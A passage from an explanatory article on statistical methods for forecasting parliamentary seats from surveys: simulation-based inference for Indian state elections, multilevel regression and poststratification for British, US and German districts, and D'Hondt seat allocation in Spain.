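In the election, the seats split 2–2–1. In the survey, they split 3–1–1 because A also leads in district 4, which B won by 2 points. A sample of 200 would wrongly show A ahead there more than a third of the time.

The simulated survey puts the parties at 41.3, 33.7 and 25%. Mitra and Dey suggest measuring closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum over the parties of

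(real survey share) × ln(real survey share / simulated survey share)

The divergence is 0 for identical shares, about 0.0001 for these vote shares, and 0.011 for a simulated survey at 36–40–24. The counts of leading parties match exactly, so the computer accepts the draw. It stores the election's seats, 2–2–1, rather than the survey's 3–1–1. After thousands of draws, the stored results show how often a 3–1–1 survey comes from a 2–2–1 parliament.

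The tolerance must be strict enough to exclude elections that do not fit the survey, but not so strict that too few results are accepted.

### More districts or more people

Mitra and Dey first tested how often a survey's own seat count is right. They simulated two elections with 10,000 voters, five districts and three parties, and surveyed each 1,000 times, questioning 10% of the voters in every district. The survey gave the exact seat split 65.4% of the time in the election with vote shares of 40, 35 and 25% and seats split 2–2–1, and 53.7% of the time in the election with vote shares of 50, 40 and 10% and seats split 3–1–1. Each figure comes from a single simulated election and depends on how close the district races were.

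They then simulated a million voters in 100 districts and asked whether a survey should cover more districts or question more people. When γ was 0.9, covering more districts clearly helped, while questioning more people had no clear effect. When γ was 0.7, questioning more people clearly helped, and covering more districts made less difference.

At 0.9, districts differ widely and many have a clear leader that a moderate sample will identify. The main risk is surveying an unrepresentative set of districts. If a party holds 47 of 100 seats and a survey correctly identifies the winner in 50 random districts, the survey's estimate of the party's seat share still has a standard error of 5 points. With 10 districts, it is 15 points. At 0.7, almost any set of districts is representative, but the leads are small, so a modest sample often puts the wrong party ahead.

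Mitra and Dey repeated the experiment with surveys simulated from the results of Indian state elections in Tripura, Himachal Pradesh, Gujarat and Karnataka. In most cases, surveying more districts again improved the seat estimates, while surveying more people did not. The best-fitting γ was around 0.9 in all four states. The paper does not make clear whether the total number of respondents stayed the same as the survey covered more districts. But extra respondents had little effect on their own, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement.

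### Recovering the results of four states

Estimating seats by counting which party leads among each district's respondents distorts seat shares when the samples are small. Suppose one party has 52% of the vote in every district and its only rival has 48%, so the first party wins every seat. With 3 respondents per district, it leads in only 53% of the samples, so its estimated seat share is about 53% instead of 100%. The estimate rises to 66% with about 100 respondents per district and 90% with about 1,000.

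The simulations can correct this distortion because the simulated surveys contain it too. In one test, the true split of 100 seats was 71–27–2 and the survey's count was 54–34–12. Among the results that Mitra and Dey compared, the true one still had the highest posterior density.

They simulated five surveys for each of the four states. The table gives seat shares for three of the states, with the parties in order of their votes. "Survey" is the median of the five surveys, and "most likely" is the result with the highest posterior density.

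| State | Votes, % | Actual seats, % | Survey, % | Most likely, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himachal Pradesh | 45–43–12 | 59–37–4 | 53–40–7 | 54–44–2 |
| Gujarat | 56–30–14 | 88–9–3 | 87–9–3 | 88–9–3 |
| Karnataka | 46–39–15 | 61–30–9 | 62–28–10 | 61–30–9 |

The most likely seat shares for Himachal Pradesh come from the paper's table, but its text gives them as 60–40–0. Which figures are right determines whether the method beats the survey's simple count, which has an RMSE of 4.2 points. The method's RMSE is 5.1 with the table's figures and 2.9 with the text's. Mitra and Dey repeated both sets of figures in the version they published at a 2024 conference.

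The perfect results for Gujarat and Karnataka look better than they are because Mitra and Dey calculated the posterior density only for a limited list of possible election results that included the actual one. A forecaster before an election would not know which result to include, and might find that another result close to the actual one fits slightly better.

The method failed in Tripura. The second party won 38% of the vote and 23% of the seats there, while the third won 22% of the seats with only 20% of the vote, because its support was extremely uneven. The polarization model could not produce such a result with any γ. The concentration model gave a posterior with several separate peaks. At the highest peak, the first party won 55 of the 60 seats. At the next, where the density was only about 10% lower, the second party won 29 seats and the first won 26. The same five surveys therefore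 fitted a landslide for the first party and a narrow defeat for it almost equally well.

The actual seat split was about 33–14–13. The closest result among the ten most likely was 35–13–12, with a density about 1,000 times lower than that of the landslide.

Mitra and Dey also tried a method without simulated elections for Tripura, using one Dirichlet update for the vote shares and another for the seat shares. None of its ten most likely results gave the third party more than 2 seats. Updating votes and seats separately can also give a high probability to a seat split that is impossible with the vote shares paired with it.

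### The prior and the number of surveys

Mitra and Dey used a single survey of 1% of voters in a quarter of Himachal Pradesh's districts to test how much the prior matters. In that survey, the parties had 48, 42 and 10% of the vote and 76, 16 and 8% of the seats.

| Prior parameters | Most likely seats, % |
|---|---|
| 6, 12, 2 | 59–40–1 |
| 8, 10, 2 | 72–28–0 |
| 9, 9, 2 | 63–37–0 |
| 10, 8, 2 | 65–31–4 |
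| 12, 6, 2 | 78–22–0 |

The first party's most likely seat share ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the prior. The parameters of each prior add up to 20, which gives it the weight of about 20 respondents. It can still matter this much because the survey's 42,000 respondents, 1% of the state's voters, live in only 17 of the 68 districts. If a party's share varies between districts by 15 points, which is typical of γ = 0.9, its average over 17 districts has a standard error of about 3 points, however many people answer in each. The survey is then no more precise than a simple random sample of about 250 voters.

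The prior does not explain all of the variation, because the first party's seat share does not rise steadily as the prior becomes more favourable to it. Some of the differences probably come from the limited list of results that Mitra and Dey compared. With five surveys, results close to the actual one generally had higher densities under all five priors.

Adding surveys helped, but slowly. With two surveys, the second party won more seats than the first in seven of the ten most likely results, although it actually won far fewer. With 20 surveys, it still did so in three of the ten. Twenty surveys of this size would require 840,000 interviews.

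### From simulated to real surveys

Mitra and Dey simulated all these surveys from the true results, assuming random samples and truthful answers, and then analysed them under the same assumptions. Real polls also contain errors that the simulations leave out. If a poll overstates a party by 3 points everywhere, the computer will mostly accept simulated elections that also overstate it by 3 points.

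Real surveys also sample far fewer voters than the simulated ones. Mitra and Dey's simulated surveys often covered 1% to 10% of all voters, and 10% of Karnataka's voters is 3.6 million people. For the Indian general election of 1998, the magazine Frontline and its polling partner CMS interviewed 8,900 voters in 61 of the 543 districts, according to Frontline's *The methodology*. That is about 146 per surveyed district, compared with about 2,500 in the simulated surveys of Himachal Pradesh. The simulations could use realistic sample sizes, but the posterior would be wider and depend more on the prior and on γ.

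Pollsters do not always choose districts at random either. The Center for the Advanced Study of India's *2014 Lok Pre-Election Surveys* (2014) describes random selection as typical, but Frontline chose each district to represent a cluster of similar ones. Well-chosen clusters would make such a poll more accurate than one that selected districts at random, so the survey model would overstate the poll's uncertainty.

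The districts in the election models are also invented, so the models cannot forecast a particular real district or use its past results, even though those results are informative. In simulations for the 2026 paper, Mitra found that estimating the swing since the last election generally takes fewer respondents than estimating the new result directly. The British exit poll relies on the same advantage.

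Mitra and Dey's description of their work as the "first-ever probabilistic model" for surveys of district-based elections is too broad. Hanretty and colleagues had published probabilities for every British district in 2015, and Garcia Montalvo and colleagues had weighted simulated Spanish elections by how well they fitted the polls. In India, a team led by Rajeeva Karandikar had forecast the makeup of parliaments from surveys for two decades, according to Karandikar's *Forecasting models*.

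An earlier statistical model also forecast seats from an Indian survey. For the 2019 general election, Cerina and Duch (2021), in *Polling India via regression and post-stratification of non-probability online samples*, surveyed 5,807 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and 1,633 Facebook users. They adjusted these unrepresentative samples to match the population and used uniform swing to forecast seats. They underestimated the winning alliance's vote share by 3.2 percentage points and missed its seat total by 26.

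The new part of Mitra and Dey's method simulates how surveying only some districts distorts the seat count, then uses those simulations to infer the election result from the survey.

### Checking a survey after the election

The same simulations can run in the other direction. Once the result is known, a critic can ask how likely an honest random survey was to give the figures that a pollster published. Mitra and Dey measure this with the ratio

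p(survey | actual result) / p(survey)

To estimate the denominator, the computer draws many elections from the prior, simulates a survey of each, and calculates the fraction of surveys close to the published one. For the numerator, it calculates the same fraction using only elections whose vote and seat shares are close to the actual result. A ratio of 10 means that the published figures were ten times as likely given the actual result as under the prior. Mitra and Dey treat a ratio above 1 as support for the survey, and a ratio of 1 or less as a reason for doubt.

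They tested the ratio on three kinds of simulated survey, with 100 of each kind per state. Genuine surveys sampled the real election. Fake surveys sampled an unrelated election drawn from the prior. Skewed surveys mixed a genuine survey with one in which a random party received every vote. The table gives the average ratios.

| Kind of survey | Tripura | Himachal Pradesh | Gujarat | Karnataka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
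| Genuine | 10.9 | 17.1 | 4.6 | 30.3 |
| Skewed | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Fake | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Genuine surveys had the highest average ratio in every state, but a threshold of 1 would not separate them from the rest, because skewed surveys also averaged more than 1 in every state. In theory, fake surveys should average about 1, because a few match the result by luck and their high ratios offset the many low ones. The averages also do not show how much the ratios of the three kinds of survey overlap, so they cannot be used to work out how often the test would wrongly flag a genuine survey.

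Mitra and Dey's second measure divides the density of the published survey by the density of the most likely survey. Honest surveys seldom match the most likely figures, so they have low ratios too. With three parties, the average for honest surveys would be about 0.25 if their errors were roughly normal and the vote and seat errors were independent. The genuine surveys averaged 0.41 in Himachal Pradesh but 0.05 in Karnataka and 0.07 in Tripura, where the election models could not reproduce the result. A critic who saw the low ratio in Tripura might blame the pollster for a fault in the model.

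A low ratio means the published figures are hard to reconcile with the combination of the result, the election model and random sampling. Any of the assumptions may be wrong. Voters may have changed their minds after the interviews, or one party's supporters may have refused to take part. Many pollsters also forecast seats from estimated swings rather than by counting the leading party in each surveyed district, so the survey model does not describe their method.

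The ratio also does not give the probability of fraud, which depends on how common fraud is and on what figures a dishonest pollster would publish. Suppose 5% of pollsters skew their surveys, and the published figures are ten times as likely to come from a skewed survey as from an honest one. The probability that this pollster skewed the survey is then 0.05 × 10 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95), or about 34%. A high ratio does not prove honesty, because a pollster who interviewed nobody and copied the average of accurate competitors would also have a high ratio.

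## How can one large survey estimate every district?

Forecasters can use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to predict results in real districts from one large national survey, which Mitra and Dey's simulations can't do. They estimate from the survey how each type of voter votes in each kind of place, work out how many voters of each type live in each district, and add up the predicted votes.

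### A model of vote choice

A type of voter is a combination of characteristics, for example women aged 30 to 44 who have a degree and voted Labour last time. For voters of type t in district i, the model gives each party j a score u and converts the scores into probabilities:

Pₜᵢⱼ = exp(uₜᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₜᵢₖ)

Statisticians call this a multinomial logit. The sum runs over all parties, so the probabilities add up to one, and the difference between two parties' scores is the log-ratio of their probabilities. The score combines the effects of the person and the place:

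- uₜᵢⱼ = aⱼ + age effect + education effect + past-vote effect + ηᵢⱼ
- ηᵢⱼ ~ Normal(Xᵢβⱼ, τⱼ²)

Here aⱼ is the party's general popularity, and ηᵢⱼ is its extra strength or weakness in district i. The model predicts ηᵢⱼ from facts about the district, Xᵢ, such as its region and the party's last result there. The coefficients βⱼ measure how much each fact matters, and τⱼ measures how far districts typically depart from the prediction.

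The effects of personal characteristics, such as age, have normal distributions too. If the survey includes few people over 75, the estimated effect for that group stays close to the average for all ages. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues instead pulled each age group's estimate towards that of the next younger group, since people of similar ages tend to have similar opinions (*Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, 2019). This reduced bias in simulated surveys that had the wrong proportion of older people.

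*Model-Based Pre-Election Polling for National and Sub-National Outcomes* (Lauderdale, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) describes the model behind YouGov's forecast of the 2017 British election. The model set the probability of voting for a party to zero in districts where that party had no candidate. It also let the effect of a person's past vote vary with the parties' past strength in the district, because the party that voters switch to tends to depend on which parties are competitive locally.

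### Counting the voters

The forecaster needs two more numbers for each type: N, how many eligible voters of that type live in the district, and T, the fraction of them who will vote. Party j's vote share in district i is then

shareᵢⱼ = Σₜ NₜᵢTₜᵢPₜᵢⱼ / Σₜ NₜᵢTₜᵢ

The numerator is the party's expected votes, and the denominator is all expected votes. This step is the poststratification.

Suppose there are two types of voter, graduates and others, and three parties. Party A did well in district 2 at the last election, which raises its score there by 0.41 and multiplies its ratio to each other party by 1.5.

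| Type and district | Eligible voters | Turnout | Votes cast | A–B–C, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, district 1 | 30,000 | 80% | 24,000 | 30–50–20 |
| Others, district 1 | 40,000 | 50% | 20,000 | 50–30–20 |
| Graduates, district 2 | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 39.1–43.5–17.4 |
| Others, district 2 | 60,000 | 50% | 30,000 | 60–24–16 |

In district 1, A receives 0.30 × 24,000 + 0.50 × 20,000 = 17,200 of the 44,000 votes. B wins the district with 40.9%, against 39.1% for A and 20% for C. If everyone voted, A would win it instead, by 41.4% to 38.6%. In district 2, A receives 55.6%, B 28.1% and C 16.3%.

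Surveys are a poor guide to turnout, because people exaggerate how often they vote and non-voters are less likely to answer. Lauderdale and colleagues therefore estimated turnout from 6,449 people interviewed after the 2010 and 2015 elections, and assumed that turnout patterns would not change much. But in 2017, turnout rose more in Labour strongholds than elsewhere. With the actual turnout in each district, the model would have put the Conservative lead at 2.2 points instead of 3.4, closer to the true 2.5. A turnout model can have the same structure as the vote model, but with only two outcomes. In *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026), for example, the probability that a person votes is Φ(sum of effects).

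The population table is hard to build because no British census records how people voted. Lauderdale and colleagues started from a large official survey and assigned each person in it a district, a 2015 vote and a vote in the 2016 EU referendum, based on how people with the same characteristics had voted. They then used raking, which repeatedly rescales people's weights until the totals match known figures, such as each party's 2015 vote in each district. According to Lauderdale, the table for the 2019 election contained 2.2 million weighted artificial people.

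### How districts borrow strength

A district's own respondents still affect its estimate, but the model limits how much. If their answers have a standard error of s, the estimate is approximately

w × survey share + (1 − w) × predicted share, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose 50% of the 16 respondents in a district support a party, while the model predicts 35% from the district's characteristics. True shares vary around such predictions with a standard deviation of 5 points. The survey share has a standard error of 12.5 points, so it gets a weight of 25/(25 + 156), or 0.14, and the estimate is about 37%. The table shows how the estimate changes with more respondents, half of whom still support the party.

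| Respondents in the district | Standard error, points | Weight of the survey | Estimate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 0.14 | 37.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 42.5 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 47.0 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 49.1 |

The 16 local answers reduce the uncertainty about the district only from 5 points to 4.6. They mainly improve the predictions for all the other districts, by helping to estimate, for example, how graduates vote or how much the last result matters. Statisticians call this borrowing strength.

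We can also estimate τ from the survey as a whole, although no single district has enough respondents to do so. If the gaps between survey and prediction have a standard deviation of 13.5 points across hundreds of districts, and sampling alone would produce 12.5, then τ, the true variation, is √(13.5² − 12.5²), or about 5 points. The real model adjusts the scores rather than the percentages and estimates everything at once. Pulling district estimates towards the predictions can make districts look too much alike. This problem, known as attenuation, affected forecasts of the 2024 British election.

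### Why past results matter more than demographics

Personal characteristics explain only part of the difference between districts. Suppose graduates are 20 points more likely than others to support a party. This would make the party's vote share only 6 points higher in a district with 50% graduates than in one with 20%. By comparison, Labour's share at the 2010 British election had a standard deviation of 14.6 points between districts. A party's last result in a district reflects local history, loyalties and other influences that a census does not measure.

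*Comparing Strategies for Estimating Constituency Opinion from National Survey Samples* (Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, 2018) tested the parts of the method on that election, using a survey of 12,177 voters, or 19.3 per district. Estimates based only on each district's own respondents had an average error of 9.3 to 9.6 points, depending on the party. Pulling the estimates towards the national average reduced the error to 8.6 points for the Conservatives, 8.8 for Labour and 7.0 for the Liberal Democrats. Adding facts about districts, such as earnings, religion and population density, gave the largest and most consistent further gains. The researchers left out past vote shares because many survey questions have no past result, but they report that including those shares made the estimates substantially better.

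Personal characteristics mattered most where the sample was unrepresentative. The Liberal Democrats had 27.1% in the raw survey but 23.0% at the election. Weighting by type of voter can correct such an error if the survey reached too many people of the types that favour the party, but not if Liberal Democrats were more willing to answer than other people of the same type. As *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) points out, the model estimates how respondents vote, which may differ from how voters as a whole do. Weighting also requires matching the survey's categories to the census, which took Hanretty and colleagues as many as 80 hours.

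A forecaster who used only past results would again be applying a swing rule, but voters' personal characteristics help show where the swing will differ. In 2017, the Conservatives kept about 90% of their less qualified 2015 voters but only 80% of the more highly qualified ones. Suppose the party had won 50% of the vote in each of two districts, and highly qualified people made up a fifth of its voters in the first and three-fifths in the second. At those rates, it would lose 6 points in the first and 8 in the second, before counting any new supporters.

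### From American states to British districts

Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced MRP in 1997. *Contributions to the Measurement of Public Opinion in Subpopulations* (Munzert, 2015) describes how Park, Gelman and Bafumi applied it to the US presidential elections of 1988 and 1992. They divided voters into 64 types by sex, ethnicity, age and education. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, this made 3,264 combinations of type and place, more than the 2,193 respondents in the 1988 survey. The 1992 survey had 4,650 respondents. The average error in a state was about 4 percentage points in both elections. Lax and Phillips later found that MRP with a small sample was as accurate as taking a sample ten times as large and splitting it by state.

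For the 2012 presidential election, another team used 750,000 responses from Xbox users, 93% of them male. Their estimates of Barack Obama's share in each state were off by an average of 2.5 points. They corrected an unrepresentative sample impressively well, but they didn't test the method on sparse data, since they had about 15,000 responses per state.

YouGov's models used far fewer. Lauderdale and colleagues published the final account of the first three in 2020, in *Model-based pre-election polling for national and sub-national outcomes*.

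| Vote | Respondents | Areas | Respondents per area |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU referendum, 2016 | 48,738 | 380 local authorities | 128 |
| US president, 2016 | 81,246 | 50 states and Washington, DC | 1,593 |
| British parliament, 2017 | 55,707 | 632 districts | 88 |
| British parliament, 2019 | 105,612 | 632 districts | 167 |

The US model had the most respondents per area, but its RMSE for the lead in each state was 7.3 points, barely better than the 7.5 for uniform swing given the correct national result. The researchers suggest that British districts may be easier to model than US states. With 632 areas, a model can use many more facts about places, and errors in individual districts have more chance to cancel out in the seat totals.

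MRP samples now range from about 6,000 to 100,000 people, according to the British Polling Council's *BRIEFING*, an explainer for journalists. A sample of 6,000 averages fewer than ten people per British district, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the model.

The ranges around district estimates have been too narrow. In 2017, YouGov's 95% ranges for the Conservative lead over Labour contained the result in 86% of districts, even though the researchers had added random error to allow for faults in the polls.

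### Surprises in a single district

MRP works when similar people in similar places vote alike, so it is weak in districts where local factors make people vote differently. In 2017, the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru gained Ceredigion by 104 votes, contrary to the model's prediction. Lauderdale and colleagues note that four parties were competitive there, which is so unusual that data from other districts were of little help in predicting the result.

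A popular independent is even harder to estimate. YouGov showed respondents the names of their local candidates, but the model grouped independents with minor-party candidates as "Other". Suppose an independent has 40% support in a district, and the survey finds the same share among 150 respondents there. The model predicts 5%, and τ is only 2 points because candidates in this category nearly always do about as badly as predicted. The survey's weight is then 0.2, and the estimate is 12%.

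Even with 1,000 respondents, the estimate would be only 27%, because the model treats such a result as almost impossible. If the forecaster allowed 15 points of variation in districts with a prominent independent, the original 150 respondents would give an estimate of 38%. The forecaster therefore has to know which districts are unusual and either change the model for them or use their local polls separately.

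The same problem arises when voters are angry about a hospital closure, or when a party has won a by-election (a vote to fill a vacant seat between general elections). A forecaster can add the by-election result to the facts about the district. But few districts have had a recent by-election, so the survey provides little evidence of how much weight to give the result.

Local polls can help, but only in the districts they cover. Hanretty and colleagues used them for their 2015 forecast, and even in that exceptional year they covered only about a fifth of British districts. Forecasters who rely on them would miss a surprise in a district that nobody thought to poll.

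New boundaries weaken the most useful predictor, which is how each district voted last time. The forecaster has to estimate how the people now living in each district voted then, as well as how many people of each type live there. Any error in dividing up the old districts' votes carries over into the forecast. Lauderdale advised readers of the 2024 forecasts to ask how each one had handled the new boundaries.

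A new party has no last result, but its support may follow other known patterns. The 2016 referendum tested this because it had no comparable earlier vote. YouGov's model used personal characteristics, past party votes and local conditions. Its estimates for local authorities correlated at 0.92 with the results, though they underestimated how much the areas differed. A new party whose support depends on a few well-known local candidates would be harder to predict.

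### When census tables are incomplete

MRP requires counts of people with each combination of characteristics, but statistical offices often withhold detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy. A forecaster may know how many graduates and how many young people live in a district, but not how many young graduates. The forecaster can assume that age and education are unrelated, or can take their relationship from a national survey and adjust it to match the local totals, a method called raking. Using the national relationship this way assumes that it is similar everywhere.

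Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any possible table would give. Suppose half the people in a district are graduates and 40% are young. The model puts a party's support at 20% among older non-graduates, and adds 20 points for graduates and 20 points for young people. The party's share is then 20 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 20, or 38%, however many people are both young and graduates.

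If support among young graduates is 80% instead of 60%, the party's share depends on how many young graduates there are. They could make up between 0% and 40% of the population, so the party's share lies between 38% and 46%. Assuming that age and education are unrelated would give 42%. With many characteristics, a computer finds the two limits by linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a sum under constraints.

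Marbach tested the bounds on four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons. The census gave the joint distribution of age, sex and education, but party support was known only as each canton's total vote shares. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate estimates within the bounds had a lower mean squared error than ordinary MRP, which weighted only by the census characteristics. The bounds were narrow partly because the model added up the effects of party and the other characteristics. When Marbach allowed these effects to depend on one another, the bounds became much wider. British election models rely on such interactions, so they may be more sensitive to errors in their population tables.

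A second test estimated support for same-sex marriage in 174 US state senate districts. Adding age to the table did not meaningfully improve the estimates, because age was a much weaker predictor than party had been in Switzerland. The bounds account only for uncertainty from the missing table, not for sampling error, and there is no particular reason to treat their midpoint as the best estimate.

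### Estimating several answers together

Researchers can also estimate a characteristic that the census lacks. In two-stage MRP, one model predicts people's party from their census characteristics, and a second predicts their opinion from those characteristics and their party. *Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025) replaces the two models with a single multinomial logit in which each combination of answers is an outcome. In the United States, three answers about party (Democrat, Republican or independent) and two about a policy make six outcomes. The same method could estimate how many people with more than one vote split their votes between parties.

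Goplerud and Auslen tested the method on six policy questions, each with about 170,000 survey respondents. They drew a sample of 2,000, estimated party and opinion together in each state, and compared the estimates with the full survey, repeating this 500 times.

| Method | Change in average error from two-stage MRP |
|---|---|
| Separate models, assuming party and opinion are unrelated | +60% |
| Multivariate MRP | +0.3% |
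| Multivariate MRP with each party's past strength in the state | −9.6% |

Without past party strength as a predictor, the new method was no better than the old one, so nearly all the improvement came from that predictor. This is further evidence that past local data matter more than refinements to the model. Multivariate MRP is attractive mainly because it can handle more than two questions and a fast approximation fits the model in about three minutes. However, the approximation measures uncertainty poorly, and Goplerud and Auslen report no uncertainty estimates. A forecaster who wanted seat probabilities would have to estimate the uncertainty another way, such as by refitting the model to many resampled surveys.

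### Districts without census tables

In Germany, detailed census tables for electoral districts were unavailable, partly because district boundaries did not match administrative ones. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert therefore used geography instead, in a study that forms part of Munzert's thesis. Neighbouring districts tend to vote alike, so their model splits the local effect on a party's support into an independent part and a part, φ, that resembles the neighbours:

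φᵢ ~ Normal(average φ of neighbouring districts, σ²/number of neighbours)

The model pulls each district's estimate towards those of its neighbours and the national average. The only other information it uses about a district is surface area, a rough measure of how urban the district is. The researchers applied the model to surveys of 5,067 voters after the 2009 German election. The average district had 17 respondents and between five and six neighbours, so its neighbours together had about 94 respondents. The table gives the average error in the parties' shares of the second vote across all 299 districts, in percentage points.

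| Party | District's own respondents | Pulled towards national average | Neighbours and area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 10.1 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| SPD | 9.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| FDP | 7.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Left | 7.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Greens | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Using geography improved the estimates for every party, but this requires a fairly large survey. When the researchers used only the 1,527 face-to-face interviews, adding neighbours and area made the estimates slightly worse than national smoothing alone for three of the five parties. The model also cannot correct an unrepresentative sample. The Greens had 13.7% in the combined surveys but 10.7% at the election, and the model overestimated them across the country.

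The researchers chose second votes because tactical voting can disrupt the smooth geographical pattern. Supporters of a small party may vote for a stronger candidate in one district but not in the next, depending on who can win there. The method is therefore less suited to plurality contests. Where census tables exist, forecasters can combine them with geography. Hanretty and colleagues found that information from neighbouring districts improved British estimates even after accounting for personal and district characteristics, and helped most when the district characteristics were poor predictors.

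## What changes with proportional seats and thresholds?

Proportional lists narrow the gap between votes and seats, but seats are still hard to forecast because parties can win only whole seats, and a small change in the votes can move a seat between parties. Many countries also give no seats to parties below a minimum share of the vote. If a party narrowly misses that minimum, its rivals can win a majority as a result.

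### The D'Hondt rule

Spain, Portugal, Poland, the Netherlands and many other countries use the D'Hondt rule. Officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, then give the district's seats to the highest quotients. The table shows a district with five seats.

| Party | Votes, % | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 13.3 | 2 |
| B | 31 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 2 |
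| C | 19 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The five highest quotients are 40, 31, 20, 19 and 15.5. If 4 points move from B to A, the parties have 44, 27, 19 and 10%. A's third quotient is then 14.7 and B's second is 13.5, so A takes the last seat from B. The result is 3–1–1–0, which gives A 60% of the seats instead of 40%. A shift of just over 2.6 points would have been enough.

Garcia Montalvo and colleagues explain the same rule as a market in which parties buy seats with votes. Every seat takes the same number of votes, set so that the parties' whole seats add up to the number in the district. If a seat takes 15% of the vote, A gets two seats and has 10 points left over, B gets two and has 1 left over, C gets one and has 4 left over, and D gets none. Leftover votes win nothing, and they are usually a larger share of a small party's vote than of a large party's, so the rule favours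 large parties.

### Small districts and geography

With the original vote shares, the parties would win 40, 31, 19 and 10 seats in a single national district with 100 seats, exactly in proportion to their votes. In twenty identical districts with five seats each, they would win 40, 40, 20 and 0 seats in total. After the 4-point shift, the totals would be 44, 27, 19 and 10 in the national district and 60, 20, 20 and 0 in the twenty small ones.

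Party D wins nothing in the small districts because its voters are spread evenly. If they all lived in ten of the districts, D would have 20% of the vote in each. In a five-seat district, any party with more than a sixth of the vote is certain of a seat, so D would win ten seats with the same number of votes. The forecaster therefore needs to know where each party's supporters live, as under the plurality rule, which is the D'Hondt rule with one seat per district.

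### From national polls to Spanish provinces

Spain elects 350 members from 52 districts, nearly all of them provinces, so a district has 6.7 seats on average. A party needs at least 3% of a province's vote to be eligible for seats there. This rule matters only in the largest provinces, because elsewhere a party usually needs far more than 3% to win a seat.

Most Spanish polls are national, so Garcia Montalvo and colleagues simulate elections province by province from a large survey and give more weight to the simulations that better fit the national polls. To forecast seats, they apply the D'Hondt rule in every province of each simulated election, add up each party's seats, and average the totals across simulations using the same weights.

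Allocating seats within each simulation is more accurate than allocating them once from the average forecast. If a party averages 10% in a five-seat province, it may get no seat under the average forecast but will win one in some simulations.

The table compares the model's average seat forecasts with those from a regression based on a party's previous seats, economic growth and the average of the polls. The comparison covers only the two established parties, the conservative PP and the socialist PSOE.

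| Election and party | Seats won | Province model | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, PP | 123 | 125.3 | 105.7 |
| 2015, PSOE | 90 | 75.5 | 137.6 |
| 2016, PP | 137 | 119.1 | 165.5 |
| 2016, PSOE | 85 | 79.7 | 113.0 |

The province model was much more accurate than the regression in all four cases, but the regression was a weak benchmark because it was fitted to only a handful of past elections and the new parties had just broken the old pattern. Errors of 14.5 and 17.9 seats are large in a parliament of 350. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues describe the Socialists' 2015 result as close to the most likely value in their seat distribution, although the average of that distribution was 14.5 seats too low.

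Some of the error arose because the survey exaggerated the differences between provinces for every party, even after the adjustment for types of voter. Pulling each province's estimate towards the national average would have helped, but the exaggeration varied in size between surveys, so the researchers could not tell in advance how much to correct.

The simulations also showed that a symmetric vote forecast can produce a skewed seat forecast. Podemos and Ciudadanos, the two new parties, were about equally likely to exceed or fall short of their expected votes, but their seat distributions had a long upper tail. Once a medium-sized party has enough votes for a first or second seat in many provinces, a further small gain in votes wins it many seats at once.

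### Seats from national vote shares alone

A much simpler method, the "pot and ladle" formula, needs no information about individual districts:

seats = p × s + p × c × n/2 − c/2

Here s is the number of seats in parliament, c is the number of districts, and n is the number of parties large enough to count. p is a party's share of the votes cast for those n parties.

The formula follows from the share of a district's vote needed to win a seat. If each seat requires a fraction 1/L of the vote, a party with share p wins pL seats, rounded down. Rounding down removes half a seat per party on average. Before rounding, the n parties' seats add up to L, and rounding removes n/2 of them. The rest must equal the district's m seats, so L = m + n/2. A party therefore expects p × (m + n/2) − ½ seats per district, and multiplying by the number of districts gives the formula.

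The name comes from picturing the lost half-seats as a common pot. Every party puts in half a seat per district, then takes seats out in proportion to its votes. A party gains if its vote share is above 1/n and loses if it is below. A party with a share below 1/(2m + n) would get a negative number of seats, so the formula leaves it out and divides the seats among the rest.

For the 20 five-seat districts, the formula gives about 46–33–17–4. Identical districts give 40–40–20–0, because each party has the same leftover votes in every district. When districts vary, B sometimes just misses its second seat and D sometimes wins its first, so the leftovers average about half a seat. Moderate variation between districts therefore makes the formula more accurate.

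The formula was tested on 86 elections in nine European countries. For 94.2% of parties, the error was less than 1.5% of all seats, or about 5 seats in the Spanish parliament. The formula gave more than 4% of seats to the wrong parties in only five elections. These tests used the actual national vote shares, so they measure only the error in converting votes to seats. Regional parties were treated separately because the formula does not fit parties that stand in only a few districts.

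Poll errors add to the error in seat forecasts. With four main parties in Spain, the formula makes one percentage point of the vote worth about 4.5 seats. The province model underestimated the Socialists' vote by 1.7 points in 2015, which would explain about 8 of the 14.5 seats it missed.

The formula is least reliable when a party's local strength is related to district size or turnout. In Portugal's 2015 election, winning a seat took about 2% of the vote in Lisbon, which had 47 seats, but about 11% in an average district outside Lisbon and Porto. A party too small to count nationally could therefore win a seat in Lisbon. In Turkey, the Kurdish party HDP ran nationwide but had most of its support in the south-east, so the correction for regional parties did not apply.

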